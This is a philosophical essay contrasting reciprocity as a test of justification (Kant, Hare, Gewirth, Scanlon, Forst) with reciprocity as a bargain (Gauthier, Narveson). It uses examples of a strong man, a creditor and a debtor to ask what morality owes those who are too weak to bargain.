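# Reciprocity as a Test of Justification and Reciprocity as a Bargain: What Morality Owes the Weak

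## Two meanings of reciprocity

Reciprocity, in moral and political philosophy, is the idea that obligations between people must be mutual. Some philosophers take this to mean that anyone who imposes a rule must accept the same rule when others apply it to him. Others take it as a condition of exchange, so that people owe each other only what it benefits each of them to give. Among people of similar strength, the two ideas tend to support the same conduct, because someone whom others can hurt as easily as he can hurt them has a selfish reason to settle for rules he could live with from either side. When one party is much weaker, the two ideas diverge, and the weaker party's claims may depend on which of them is right.

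Suppose a strong man forces a weaker neighbour to bring in his harvest. The neighbour gets no pay, cannot fight back and has nowhere else to go.

The strong man acts on the principle, roughly, that the stronger may put the weaker to work. One way to judge him is to ask whether he would accept that principle if someone stronger put him to work. If he would not, he claims a freedom from force that he refuses his neighbour, and any reason he gives the neighbour is one he would not accept himself. This test applies even if he is certain to remain the strongest man in the valley until he dies.

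The other way starts from what he would gain by holding back. The neighbour might work badly under threat and bring in more for a wage, or he might be able to set fire to the barn. Either fact would give the strong man a reason to make an agreement with him. Without such a reason, the strong man owes him nothing on this second understanding of reciprocity.

The neighbour's labour is valuable throughout, but he may lack the power to withhold it. Suppose that he harvests ten sacks under guard, and that guarding him uses up the equivalent of two, leaving the strong man eight. Working willingly, he would harvest fourteen. The disagreement point, which is what each party gets without an agreement, is then eight sacks for the strong man and none for the neighbour. Agreement would raise their combined total by six sacks. This gain is called the cooperative surplus, and the strong man does better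 by agreeing as long as the neighbour's wage is below six sacks. Now suppose that guarding requires no resources and that a frightened man harvests as much as a willing one. The surplus falls to zero and the strong man loses his reason for restraint, though the neighbour does the same work and suffers no less. David Gauthier, the best-known modern defender of morality as a bargain, would not let the strong man count what he seizes by force as part of his starting position. Much of the dispute is about whether a bargaining theory can forbid this.

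### The two demands compared

The justification test requires anyone who imposes a principle on others to accept its application to himself with the roles reversed. Kant, R. M. Hare, Alan Gewirth, T. M. Scanlon and Rainer Forst have all developed versions of this test or close relatives of it, but they disagree about what "accepting" a principle means. According to a reviewer of Forst's *The Right to Justification*, the core of his version is that nobody may claim for himself a moral status that he denies to others.

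John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the social contract tradition, also belongs here on at least one reading. Moura and Cipriani (2026), in *A centralidade da reciprocidade em Rawls*, argue that reciprocity in his work means mutual justification among free and equal people rather than a trade in advantages. On their account, a distinction between people can disadvantage someone without being arbitrary, but it is arbitrary if nobody could defend it to all the participants as a rule that anyone could accept in the others' position. They also point to a contrast in Rawls that fits the forced harvester well. People choose whether to join a game or make a trade, but slaves and serfs have no choice about the practice they are in. Rawls thought that people in such a practice can still propose principles to one another, each supposing himself similarly placed, so the practice is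 open to criticism even though they cannot leave it.

On the bargain view, people owe each other only what it serves each to exchange, so their duties depend on what the other party can offer or threaten. As Stark (2009) explains in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, this means that a person comes under justice only if others gain by cooperating with him; being a person or having interests is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson gives two reasons why anyone would accept morality: other people can prey on us, and we can all benefit from working with them. Someone who is too weak to prey on others and unable to contribute gives them neither reason.

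On the bargain view, no rules of justice exist until people have reason to adopt them. Stark points out that contractarians therefore have no prior notion of justice by which to call the situation before any agreement unjust. On this view, a strong man who mistreats a neighbour with no leverage over him commits no injustice.

| | Justification test | Bargain view |
|---|---|---|
| Question to settle | Would the person who imposes the principle accept it with the roles exchanged? | Does each party do better under shared rules than at the disagreement point? |
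| Facts that count as an answer | What the principle does to those on the receiving end, and whether the person imposing it would accept that for himself | What each party can offer, withhold or threaten |
| Whom it covers | Everyone on whom someone imposes the principle, though some versions require an ability to give and assess reasons | Everyone whose cooperation or forbearance is worth paying for |
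| What happens when power shifts | The duty stays, and whoever has become strong faces the same question | The terms change, and a party who loses all leverage loses his claims |

A contractarian can reply to the last entry under the bargain view that people known for keeping agreements find better partners, so a small change in relative strength need not upset a bargain. This seems right, but after a large and lasting change, the stronger party may no longer need such partners.

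### Retaliation and fair return

Two more familiar uses of the word are easy to confuse with these. One is retaliation, which does to the wrongdoer what he did. If the neighbour's sons grow up, overpower the strong man and march him into the fields, they have exchanged the roles in fact. The justification test exchanges them only in thought, in order to examine a principle, and the sons would have to pass it too. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, argues that even if torture were permissible when the moral stakes are high enough, we would have no right to torture captured torturers for some small moral benefit, although they would do it to us if our positions were reversed. Similarly, he argues that I must save a drowning man if I can do so at little cost, even if he would have let me drown. In both cases, what the other person would do to me does not settle how I may treat him.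 On the bargain view, the power to retaliate matters a good deal, because a party can threaten to use it.

Fair return is the repayment of benefits received. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed in 1960 that nearly every society has this norm. According to the encyclopedia article *Reciprocity, Norm of*, the norm is that people should help those who have helped them, and only the very young, the sick and the old are exempt. A society that excuses infants from repaying still treats them as members, and it must do so for some reason other than fair return, because infants have not yet helped anyone.

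More generally, duties of fair return govern how people who already have moral claims on one another should repay benefits, so they cannot be the source of those claims. Suppose the strong man feeds his captive and then demands gratitude. Whether the captive owes him anything for the food depends on whether the strong man was entitled to the harvest, or to the captive's time, and no rule about repaying benefits can settle that.

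One serious position, close to fair return, is neither selfish nor fully impartial. A person can be committed on principle to treating well those who treat him well, without calculating what he gains. Lister traces this position to Allan Gibbard, who attributed it to Rawls. Brian Barry replied that this still means returning like for like, and so still allows the exclusion of people who have no benefits to give. Lister answers by separating those who are unwilling to reciprocate from those who are unable. Someone who could share the work but refuses fails to recognise the others as equals, whereas a severely disabled person who makes no net contribution disrespects nobody. Lister would let fair sharing depend on assurance that people who can reciprocate will do so, without counting inability against anyone. This repair is attractive, but it relies on equal recognition, which a pure bargainer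 has no reason to grant.

### Contractarianism, contractualism and other labels

Contractarian theories, from Hobbes to Gauthier, derive moral rules from agreement among agents who each pursue their own ends. Contractualist theories, including Scanlon's, derive them from what people can justify to each person as an equal. The bargain view belongs with contractarianism and the justification test with contractualism, although a theory of either kind can add a good deal to the basic demand for reciprocity.

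Authors use both "contractualist" and "contractarian" loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Rawls as a paradigm contractualist. Stark calls Rawls a contractarian and uses "bargaining contractarianism" for the theories he rejects. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, applies "contractarianism" to the whole tradition and thinks that either name might suit Rawls, who draws on both self-interest and moral motives. The use of "reciprocity" is even less consistent. Rawls's essay *Justice as Reciprocity* is about principles that people can acknowledge to one another. Allen Buchanan later used the same phrase for theories that tie justice to contribution, which he contrasted with "subject-centered justice". Beaudry (2021), in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, collects this and other pairs of names for the contrast. A critic of "justice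 as reciprocity" may therefore be attacking almost the opposite of what Rawls meant.

Justice as mutual advantage, a name Lister credits to Barry, is the theory that the rules of justice are those that leave everyone who follows them better off than they would be with no rules. It is the bargain view applied to justice. The phrase alone can mislead here too, because Rawls also wrote of mutual advantage. Stark explains that Rawls measured it from an equal division, which he chose on openly moral grounds, whereas the bargaining theorist measures it from the disagreement point. The forced harvester's present position is a loss that someone has to justify when measured from equality, but the bargaining theorist treats it as the starting point because the strong man can already extract that much.

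### Having standing and getting a large share

A person has moral standing if others owe duties to them, and being protected by duties owed to someone else is not enough. If a strong man leaves his neighbour alone only because he promised the neighbour's brother that he would, the neighbour is safe, but the duty is owed to the brother. The chapter *Moral Status* holds that a being has moral status if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat it and have those obligations for its sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* is stricter, since it excludes any reason that comes from a contract or special relationship. In that stricter sense, nobody could acquire status through a bargain, so the bargain view would fail by definition. The broader sense is fairer because it leaves open whether an agreement can create duties to the people who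 make it.

Standing is also different from getting a large share. Stark gives the example of Marty and Mary, who will receive $100 only if they agree how to divide it. Marty is desperate for the money, while Mary hardly cares whether she gets any. She will accept only a split of $75 to $25 in her favour, and Marty agrees because $25 is better than nothing. Rawls would deny that this division is just, since it reflects Mary's bargaining strength, and he held that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. But Marty does have standing in the bargain, and he gets something because Mary needs his consent to get her $75.

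If Mary will instead receive the $100 whether or not Marty agrees, she has no reason to offer him a cent, though he is just as desperate as before. On the bargain view he has no complaint, because they have nothing to settle. A more generous rule for dividing gains would have helped him in the first case, but it cannot help him here because his agreement produces no gains to divide. Likewise, the neighbour in the harvest example can haggle over whether he gets one or five sacks of a six-sack surplus, but he has nothing to haggle over if there is no surplus.

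The people most exposed to this are vulnerable in the sense that they cannot add to the cooperative surplus by their own efforts, or need more from it than they add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the severely disabled, the global poor and animals among those whom contractarian theories may exclude from justice, and Cook adds children. Hume had already accepted a similar conclusion for an imagined species too weak to make its resentment felt. If a morality built on exchange could protect those who have nothing to exchange, that would be a considerable achievement, because the bargain view is meant for people who care only about their own ends and does not depend on their granting that everyone counts equally.

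If it cannot, it does not follow that the justification test is right. Cook argues that exclusion is a problem for both families of theory, because both rest on agreement and some people cannot agree to anything. Beaudry gives the example of people with severe intellectual disabilities, who seem to the self-interested bargainer to pose no threat and bring no profit, and seem to the contractualist to lack the rationality and autonomy he respects. Role reversal may have an advantage here, because it places the demand on the person who imposes the principle, and the person subject to the principle need not be able to speak. But role reversal has its own difficulty with the strong man. Cook notes that Scanlon's theory presupposes people who already want to live with others on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. The strong man may not want this, and anyone who puts the test to him still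 has to explain why he should care whether he passes.

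## How the justification test works

Other people can work out whether the strong man passes the justification test even if he does not care about passing it. They state the principle he acts on without naming anyone, swap the roles, and ask whether he could still accept the principle.

A debt is a better example than a harvest because the same person can be a creditor and a debtor at once. Suppose a creditor lends a farmer money for seed. Her crop fails, she cannot repay him, and he makes her his slave. The creditor also owes money to a merchant. If his own business failed and the merchant tried to enslave him, he would resist and object that nobody may enslave a person over a debt.

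Without names, the creditor's principle is that creditors may enslave debtors who cannot repay. Leaving out names achieves little by itself, because he could describe himself so closely that nobody else fits. "Creditors with a limp and a stone barn may enslave debtors who have neither" names no one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare called a principle universal if it refers to no individual, and general if it covers a wide class of people or acts. A universal principle can therefore be as narrow as the creditor likes. But when he exchanges roles, he has to imagine that the merchant has the limp and the barn and he has neither, and he is no more willing to become a slave on those terms.

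The last step is harder, because philosophers disagree about what it means for him to accept the principle.

### Wanting and willing

The oldest answer is that the creditor accepts a way of treating people if he would want others to treat him that way. This is the Golden Rule, whose most familiar wording, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule*, is "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you." The creditor would not want the merchant to enslave him, so he may not enslave the farmer. Both sides of the dispute about reciprocity can use the rule. *The Golden Rule and the Requirement of Universalizability* (Reinikainen 2005) points out that Hobbes, the first of the contractarians, offered a secular form of it in two passages of *Leviathan*.

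Wants are a poor measure of what is fair. Kant dismissed the rule in a footnote to *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, partly because a criminal could use it against the judge who is about to punish him. As Pogge (2011) explains, a judge would not like to spend many years in jail, so presumably she should let the murderer go. By the same reasoning, he adds, a greedy adolescent ought to write a will in favour of his rich aunt. In the debt case, the rule condemns slavery, but it also seems to condemn asking for the money back, since even a farmer who could easily pay could tell the creditor that the creditor would not like to pay either.

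The rule can also permit too much. If the creditor liked the idea of having a master, the rule would let him enslave the farmer. L. J. Russell complained in 1942, in a passage quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Revisited*, that a person would only have to consult his own tastes and needs to find out how to treat others. Kant has a similar worry about charity in his footnote, since a man might gladly agree that nobody need help him as long as he need not help anybody.

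A defender of the rule can reply that the judge's decision also affects people other than the criminal. She should put herself in the place of his victims and of anyone he might attack after his release, and she would then not want a rule that frees murderers. The creditor can similarly argue that future borrowers would be worse off if lenders could never recover a loan. *Golden Rule Reasoning, Moral Judgment, and Law* defends the rule along broadly these lines, as a principle of fairness that does not depend on what the agent and the recipient desire. I think this is the right repair, but it changes the question. The judge now considers which principle she could accept for everyone instead of how she would like to be treated, and we still need to know what accepting a principle for everyone involves.

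Kant's own answer is that she must be able to will the principle as a universal law. Kant calls the principle on which a person actually acts a maxim, and a maxim can fail this test in two ways. First, some maxims could not even exist as universal laws. In Kant's example, a man in distress borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he never will. If everyone in distress did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not borrow by making one. The farmer would have failed the test herself if she had borrowed with a false promise like his.

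The creditor's maxim does not seem to fail in this way. Several ancient societies allowed creditors to enslave defaulters, and people still borrowed. If his maxim fails, it must be because he can conceive of such a world but cannot will it. He has purposes, whatever they are, and a law of debt slavery would let other people prevent him from pursuing any of them. Someone serious about pursuing any purposes cannot also will such a law.

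A creditor with enough gold may be unmoved, since he never expects to default. Derek Parfit pressed an objection of this kind, about people who could never change places with those they harm. Kant can answer that moral obligation cannot depend on people's particular circumstances, such as the creditor's gold. (Rawls later built this idea into his theory by having people choose principles without knowing which position they occupy.) But if the creditor may not rely on anything that distinguishes him from the farmer, the test now measures what any rational agent would will rather than what he himself wills, which is harder to find out.

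The wording of the maxim also causes trouble. The creditor might say that his maxim is to enslave farmers who borrow in a wet spring and default before the first frost. If every creditor did that, the world would look much like ours, and he could will it without much risk. Kantians can answer that he can't choose his maxim after the fact. He would still have seized the farmer if the spring had been dry, so the weather had nothing to do with why he acted. I think this answer succeeds in most cases, though it requires an honest account of his motives, and he may be the only person who can give one.

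### Prescribing for every role

Hare kept Kant's demand for universal principles but tied it to the meaning of moral words. He held that when we say someone ought to do something, we prescribe it, roughly as an order does, for every similar case.

His best-known example, from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), is close to ours. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to imprison their debtors. If B just decides to imprison A, there may be nothing to say to him. But if he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle about what creditors should do, and by that principle C ought to imprison him. B is unlikely to be willing to prescribe that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Hare thought the argument would work even if B owed nothing to anyone, because B would still be prescribing that he himself be imprisoned if he were ever in A's situation.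 Our creditor therefore cannot escape the argument by paying off the merchant. His principle fails because he cannot honestly give up his preference for remaining free.

So far, the test has relied on the creditor's own preferences, so a creditor with unusual tastes could still pass it. Hare tightened the argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981). When I imagine myself in your position, I must also imagine having your preferences and give them the weight they would have if they were mine. A creditor who would not mind having a master must therefore give full weight to the farmer's horror of it. *Golden Rule Reasoning, Moral Judgment, and Law* considers Hare's the most successful attempt to stop people from projecting their own values onto others. Under Hare's version, the judge can also sentence the murderer, because she must count the preferences of his potential victims as well as his.

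One difficulty is that counting everyone's preferences in this way leads to a form of utilitarianism, as Hare accepted. Suppose the farmer's preference against slavery has a strength of 90 and the creditor's preference for her labour has a strength of 30, so the creditor fails the test. If her forced labour also makes grain slightly cheaper for forty households, each with a preference of strength 3 for cheaper grain, the total in favour of slavery rises to 150 and the creditor passes. Hare could reply that real slavery never produces such numbers, because it does far more harm to slaves than good to anyone else. He may well be right about the facts, but the farmer might reasonably want her freedom not to depend on how many people would benefit from her enslavement.

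The logic of moral language may also not be enough to support this test. Zeno Vendler argued that "I" merely picks out whoever is speaking. This does not imply a bare subject who could have occupied any role, so "I might have been the farmer" may not describe a real possibility. Hare did not want to defend bare subjects, but he still held that "I might be Napoleon" makes sense, and that a world in which it was true would differ from ours while having all the same universal properties.

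The encyclopedia entry suggests that Hare could have settled for something more modest, since the creditor can imagine what it is like to be the farmer without supposing that he might have been her. This is surely possible, and it might well make the creditor hesitate. But if he imagined her life vividly and still gave her preferences less weight than his own, that would not show that he contradicted himself. Equal weight looks to me like a good moral demand that Hare has added to the meaning of "ought" rather than derived from it. Hare also conceded that anyone can avoid the argument by declining to make moral judgments, and in 1963 he allowed that a fanatic who sincerely accepted slavery for himself could pass the test.

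### Claiming a right as an agent

Alan Gewirth tried to argue without assuming any initial commitment to morality. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he starts from the fact that people act for purposes, which the creditor can hardly deny about himself. Gewirth argues that every agent needs freedom and well-being to act successfully. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced and informed choice. Well-being ranges from life, health and food to education and income. The argument runs as follows, in a version adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*.

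1. I act for purposes that I regard as good, at least in the sense that I think them worth pursuing.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purposes, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people should not interfere with my having them.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. What gives me this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes to fulfil.
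7. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth's supreme principle follows from the last step. It requires people to act in accord with the rights of those their actions affect, as well as their own. The creditor's principle fails because it is inconsistent with a claim he cannot help making. He claims freedom because he is an agent, but he denies it to the farmer, who is also an agent.

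The obvious way out is to change step 6 so that the creditor has his right because he is an agent *who pays his debts*. Notes on Gewirth from an ethics course at Pomona College (2021) reconstruct Gewirth's answer, with being American or being male as the suggested qualification. If the creditor had the right to freedom only because he was solvent, he would have to accept losing it if he went bankrupt. But he would still have purposes and need freedom to pursue them, so by steps 1 to 5 he would still have to claim the right. The qualification therefore contradicts the argument that led him to claim the right.

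Step 5 is more doubtful. At that point the right is only prudential, meaning that the creditor claims it for his own interests. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth says that a claim becomes moral only when the person making it is also concerned to uphold other people's interests. Still, even claiming a prudential right involves saying what other people should do, and it is not clear that needing something commits me to that. Two wrestlers each need to pin the other to win, but neither has to think that the other should let him. The creditor might likewise need his freedom, and fight for it, without claiming that anyone ought to leave him alone.

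Gewirth replies that an agent who claims no right must regard it as acceptable for others to leave him without freedom, which he cannot do if he must have freedom. I don't think this works as it stands, because "acceptable" has two meanings here. The creditor cannot be content to lose his freedom, but he can consistently think the merchant would break no rule by taking it, just as a wrestler can hate losing without thinking his opponent did anything wrong. Someone who thinks this has claimed no right, so there is no right for Gewirth to extend to the farmer.

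Our creditor does more than bar the door. He shouts that nobody may enslave a man over a debt, which is a claim about what the merchant is bound to do. If the creditor's having purposes of his own is enough to bind the merchant, the farmer's having them must be enough to bind the creditor. The argument may therefore be weak against someone who only ever fights but very strong against someone who complains, as most people who coerce others do when they are coerced themselves.

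If the argument works, it shows that every rational agent must *believe* that all agents have these rights, not that they actually have them. Gewirth did not regard this as a defect, because he thought a rational agent ought to do just what he is rationally justified in thinking he ought to do. The rights also require more than non-interference. According to the encyclopedia article, agents must help others to have freedom and well-being if those others cannot secure them on their own and the help involves no comparable loss. If the creditor has a full granary and the farmer is starving after her bad harvest, he may have to feed her, even if she will never be able to do anything for him.

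### Having no reasonable objection

Hare and Gewirth both look for the fault in the creditor's own commitments. T. M. Scanlon instead begins with what the creditor could say to the farmer. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an act is wrong if it violates any set of general principles that nobody could reasonably reject as the basis of an informed and unforced agreement. The agreement need not actually take place. We apply the test by asking what each person could object to and how serious that objection is compared with other people's objections to the alternatives.

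One principle for dealing with default allows creditors to enslave the debtor. Another allows them to take property she can live without and a share of her later earnings, but leaves her free. The debtor objects to the first because she would lose control of her whole life. The creditor objects to the second because he would get less money and wait longer for it. Her objection is much weightier, so she can reasonably reject the first principle, while he cannot reasonably reject the second. He can still refuse to go along with it, but refusal is not a reasonable objection, however much power he has.

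Even if the farmer had signed a contract pledging herself during a hungry spring, that would not help the creditor. Her signature shows what she would agree to when the alternative was starvation. Scanlon's question is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that creditors may enforce such pledges, and she could reasonably reject that too.

The forty households with cheap grain also fare differently under this test. Each can object that grain would cost a little more if the farmer were free, but none of these objections, taken one at a time, is nearly as strong as hers. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, explains how this differs from theories that assess principles by the total welfare they produce. For Scanlon, people's interests matter because they give individuals grounds for accepting or rejecting principles. The farmer could reasonably reject a way of arguing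 that gave her well-being no weight. Whether contractualists can always avoid adding up smaller objections is disputed, but in this case comparing individuals protects her better than summing their preferences does.

A common complaint, which Suikkanen lists among the main ones in *Contractualism*, is that the justification test is redundant. The farmer can reasonably reject slavery because it is terrible for her. But then slavery already seems wrong for that reason, and her power to reject it seems to add nothing.

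Suppose the creditor takes her second horse to cover the debt. This is bad for her too, perhaps very bad. But if creditors could never recover anything, nobody would lend to farmers, and next year's farmers would have a stronger objection to that than she has to losing the horse. The test makes us compare her objection with those other people would have to the alternative, which we would miss if we considered only how bad things were for her. So I doubt that the redundancy objection succeeds, though it does show that much of applying the test is judging how serious the objections are.

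It may also help to separate two of Scanlon's claims, as Everson does in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*. The first is that an act is right if and only if principles that nobody could reasonably reject permit it. The second is that one ought to treat rational creatures only in ways allowed by principles they could not reasonably reject. Someone who believes that cruelty alone makes slavery wrong will deny that Scanlon has explained its wrongness, but can still accept the second claim, under which the farmer is the person the creditor has to answer to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is how contractualism interprets Kant's idea of never treating people merely as means, since I am guided by a principle that you yourself could authorise.

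The test depends heavily on what "reasonably" means. Rainer Forst, a Frankfurt political philosopher in the Kantian tradition, tries to say what makes an objection reasonable. In *The Right to Justification*, he gives two criteria, reciprocity and generality, and divides reciprocity into two parts.

Reciprocity of content means that nobody may refuse others the particular demands that he makes for himself. The creditor fails this requirement most plainly, because he demands that the merchant leave him free but refuses the same demand from the farmer. Reciprocity of reasons means that nobody may simply assume that others share his values and interests, or appeal to higher truths that they do not accept. If the creditor said that service purifies a defaulter's soul, and that he would willingly be purified himself, his demands would be consistent, but he would be imposing a religious doctrine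 on a farmer who may not believe it. He would also violate reciprocity of reasons if he told her that people like her are happier with a master.

Generality means that everyone affected by a norm must be able to share the reasons for it. Suppose the town's creditors and its richer borrowers unanimously agree to allow debt slavery in return for lower interest rates. Each of them may sincerely accept the small risk of becoming a slave. But their agreement leaves out the objections of the poor farmers, who bear most of the risk, and of any children born to the slaves.

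Forst concludes that everyone has a veto over norms that cannot be justified to them reciprocally and generally. The veto is qualified, because otherwise the creditor could block the farmer's release on the ground that he would lose her labour, a reason he would never accept from the merchant. People can thus sort better objections from worse ones even if they never reach a consensus. Forst also thinks this improves on Kant's procedure, in which the agent decides alone whether he could will his maxim. Under Forst's test, he has to justify himself to the people he affects, and they may tell him things about slavery that he would not have thought of.

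This gives us a better reply to Kant's criminal than the Golden Rule could. According to Forst's *The Justification of Basic Rights* (2017), people keep their right to justification even when others rightly accuse them of horrendous crimes. The criminal is therefore entitled to an answer from the judge. She can tell him that he relies on the law to protect him from violence and cannot claim this protection while denying it to everyone else. He may dislike the answer, but it is hard to see what objection would satisfy Forst's criteria.

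Besch, in *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons*, argues that these criteria lead to a vicious regress and that people could not use them in practice. As I understand it, the worry is roughly that to know whether a reason passes, I have to know whether anyone could reasonably reject it. But a reasonable rejection must itself rest on reasons that pass, so I would need to have applied the criteria before I could apply them.

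The objection is weaker when the fault lies in the content of a demand. We can find the creditor's inconsistency just by comparing what he shouts at the merchant with what he does to the farmer. Forst also treats the results as provisional. In *The Right to Justification*, a claim stands as long as nobody has an objection to it that meets the criteria, so people can start with the objections they have and revise their conclusions later. That may be enough to stop the regress in practice. Besch's worry seems more serious for disputes about religion or the good life, where people disagree about which of their reasons others ought to accept.

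### What the farmer can offer or threaten

Suppose the farmer is the best ploughwoman in the district and has four armed brothers. On the bargain view, the creditor has good reason to offer her terms. If she is instead lame and has no family, he may have no reason to offer her anything. Her claim does not depend on this difference under any version of the justification test. The creditor is just as unwilling to be a slave when he imagines himself in a lame woman's place, and she still has purposes that she cannot pursue without freedom. She can still object that he would take away her whole life, and he still has no answer that he would accept if the merchant gave it to him.

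Usefulness and danger do sometimes matter, but in a different way. In Hare's weighing, a skilled ploughwoman's usefulness may count against her, because her creditor has a stronger preference for keeping her. On Scanlon's account, if she threatens to burn down her neighbours' houses, their objection to leaving her at large may justify restraining her, but not selling her. A critic of Forst in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a woman who shoots her attacker. The danger he poses affects what she may do to him, but on one reading of Forst that the critic considers, her act must still be justifiable to him, even though she need not actually give him a justification.

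The farmer's strength or weakness can therefore change what is at stake for other people, and sometimes what they may do, but it does not determine whether her own objection counts. Infants and animals raise harder questions because they cannot state objections or assess reasons, but the lame farmer can do both. The creditor has to be able to answer her, even if he has nothing to gain from her work or fear from her anger.

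## Whether the strong can pass the test, and who may ask for reasons

The creditor was easier to argue with in one respect, because he was afraid of the merchant. The strong man who forces his neighbour to bring in the harvest is afraid of nobody. Suppose he also acts on the principle that the stronger may rule the weaker. This principle names no one, and he has not added details such as limps or stone barns to make it favour him. He sincerely accepts that if someone stronger came into the valley, that person could put him to work too.

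A strong person who claims a right to command is formally consistent, because he grants the same right to anyone stronger than he is and so makes no exception of himself. For the same reason, he also seems to satisfy Forst's reciprocity of content, which the creditor clearly failed.

### People who will never change places

Kant's test requires more than consistency, since the strong man must be able to will that everyone act as he does. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) argues that the test works best for acts that many people could perform, that have much the same effects however many people perform them, and whose burdens fall more or less at random.

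Imagine ten households. Whenever one exploits another, it gains two sacks of grain and its victim loses five. If each household exploits one other, chosen at random, each can expect to gain two sacks and lose five, so none could rationally will the practice. Now suppose that five households are strong, five are weak, and the weak cannot exploit anyone. When each strong household exploits a weak one, it gains two sacks and loses nothing. As long as they stay strong, the strong households could will that everyone who is able to exploit others should do so.

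One of Parfit's real cases of this kind is a white hotel owner in the age of segregation who turns away black guests. He could will that every hotel owner do the same, because every hotel owner around him already does. He could even will that everyone, including the guests he turns away, believe his conduct is right. Kant imagined a wrongdoer whose maxim is not yet a universal law, such as a man who makes false promises while most people keep theirs. But a whole class of people may already act on a bad maxim, and they may owe their privileges partly to all of them doing so.

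Parfit thinks a Kantian cannot reply that willing such a world is irrational because it is so bad for other people. The formula is supposed to tell us which acts are wrong, so we cannot apply it by assuming that wrong acts are irrational. We also cannot assume that rationality requires us to care much about other people's well-being. The idea behind the formula was that even someone who could rationally do wrong could not rationally will that everybody do it.

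Describing the act more abstractly does not help much either. If we describe a rich man who gives nothing to the poor as giving nothing to people whose financial position is the opposite of his, then in willing his maxim he also wills that the poor give nothing to him. He can readily will that, because the poor have nothing to give. The strong man would likewise risk little by willing that everyone exploit everyone else, since a weak neighbour who tried to exploit him would fail.

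Parfit calls this the impartiality objection in the lecture and the Non-Reversibility Objection in the first volume of *On What Matters* (2011). The objection is that Kant's formula fails to condemn wrongdoers who do to others what nobody could do to them.

*Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* (2012), a commentary on a draft of that book, gives the Kantian reply that the strong man's underlying maxim is to exploit others' vulnerabilities in order to master them. As a universal law, this maxim would allow others to exploit his vulnerabilities too, and everyone has some. The reply has some force against any actual strong man, since he has to sleep, gets sick and will grow old.

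But it shows only that the maxim *could* turn against him, whereas Parfit considers what he could rationally will given what is likely to happen. If he has loyal sons and a full barn, he may judge that forty years of free labour are worth a small risk of a bad old age. That judgement becomes more sensible the weaker his neighbours are, and it is odd for a moral test to depend on how weak they are.

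Parfit thinks the Golden Rule, which Kant dismissed, does better in these cases, because slave-owners would not will slavery if they supposed they were going to be slaves. He also discusses three ways of bringing Kant's formula closer to the Golden Rule. Thomas Nagel would have the strong man suppose that he will occupy everyone's position. Rawls would have him choose without knowing which position is his. Scanlon would ask whether *everyone* could will the maxim as a universal law, including the neighbour.

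Parfit regards all of these as revisions of Kant rather than interpretations. Kant says that a self-reliant man cannot will that nobody help anybody, because the man would deprive himself of help he will want. Kant does not tell the man to imagine being someone else.

### A man who would accept his own subjection

People can cheat when they imagine exchanging roles. *Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* describes a racist who refuses to admit people of another race to his hotel and claims to follow the Golden Rule, because he assumes that he will always belong to the favoured race. Parfit answers that the man must imagine being in the other people's position and being like them in the relevant ways. Similarly, the strong man must imagine being in his neighbour's field without his own arms and sons to rely on, and too weak to leave.

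Most people who do this honestly will give up the principle, but Hare's fanatic will not. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) discusses people who trample on others' interests in pursuit of an ideal. His main example is the fascist. A strong man who is a fanatic would hate to be ruled as much as anyone. But he cares more about his ideal that the strong should rule than about his own comfort, so he prescribes that others rule him if he is ever weak.

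This makes the fanatic harder to answer than a creditor who would like to have a master. Hare could answer that creditor by making him imagine having the farmer's tastes instead of his own. But the fanatic can fully imagine the neighbour's misery and still think the neighbour should obey.

Sincere fanatics are presumably rare. If a falling tree crushed the strong man's leg and his nephew put him to work, he might discover that he had never really believed in the rule of the stronger. But a few might go on believing in it, and a test that they pass cannot explain what they do wrong.

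Hare later tried to deal with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to treat an ideal as simply a preference about how everyone should act, whose moral weight depends on how widespread and intense such preferences are. Someone who lets his own ideal override the stronger or more widespread preferences of others is guilty of a kind of egoism. Ten households badly want the strong man to leave them alone, and their preferences outweigh his ideal.

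But suppose the valley fills up with his admirers. If enough people strongly want the strong to rule, their preferences could outweigh those of the few who have to obey. Hare could exclude desires about how other people live, and he sometimes speaks of weighing interests, which are narrower than preferences. According to the encyclopedia, however, *Moral Thinking* did not settle which preferences count, and such restrictions are embarrassing for a theory that was meant to follow from the logic of moral words. Even with the restriction, the neighbour's freedom would depend on the total of the preferences or interests that remained.

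The neighbour can give the fanatic a simpler answer: "You would accept this, but I don't, and you haven't told me why I should." This is a good answer under Scanlon's test, because a principle fails if anyone could reasonably reject it, even if the strong man is willing to be ruled under it himself. The neighbour's objection is that he would lose control of his whole life, while the strong man's only objection to the alternative is that he would lose free labour and the satisfaction of seeing his ideal in practice.

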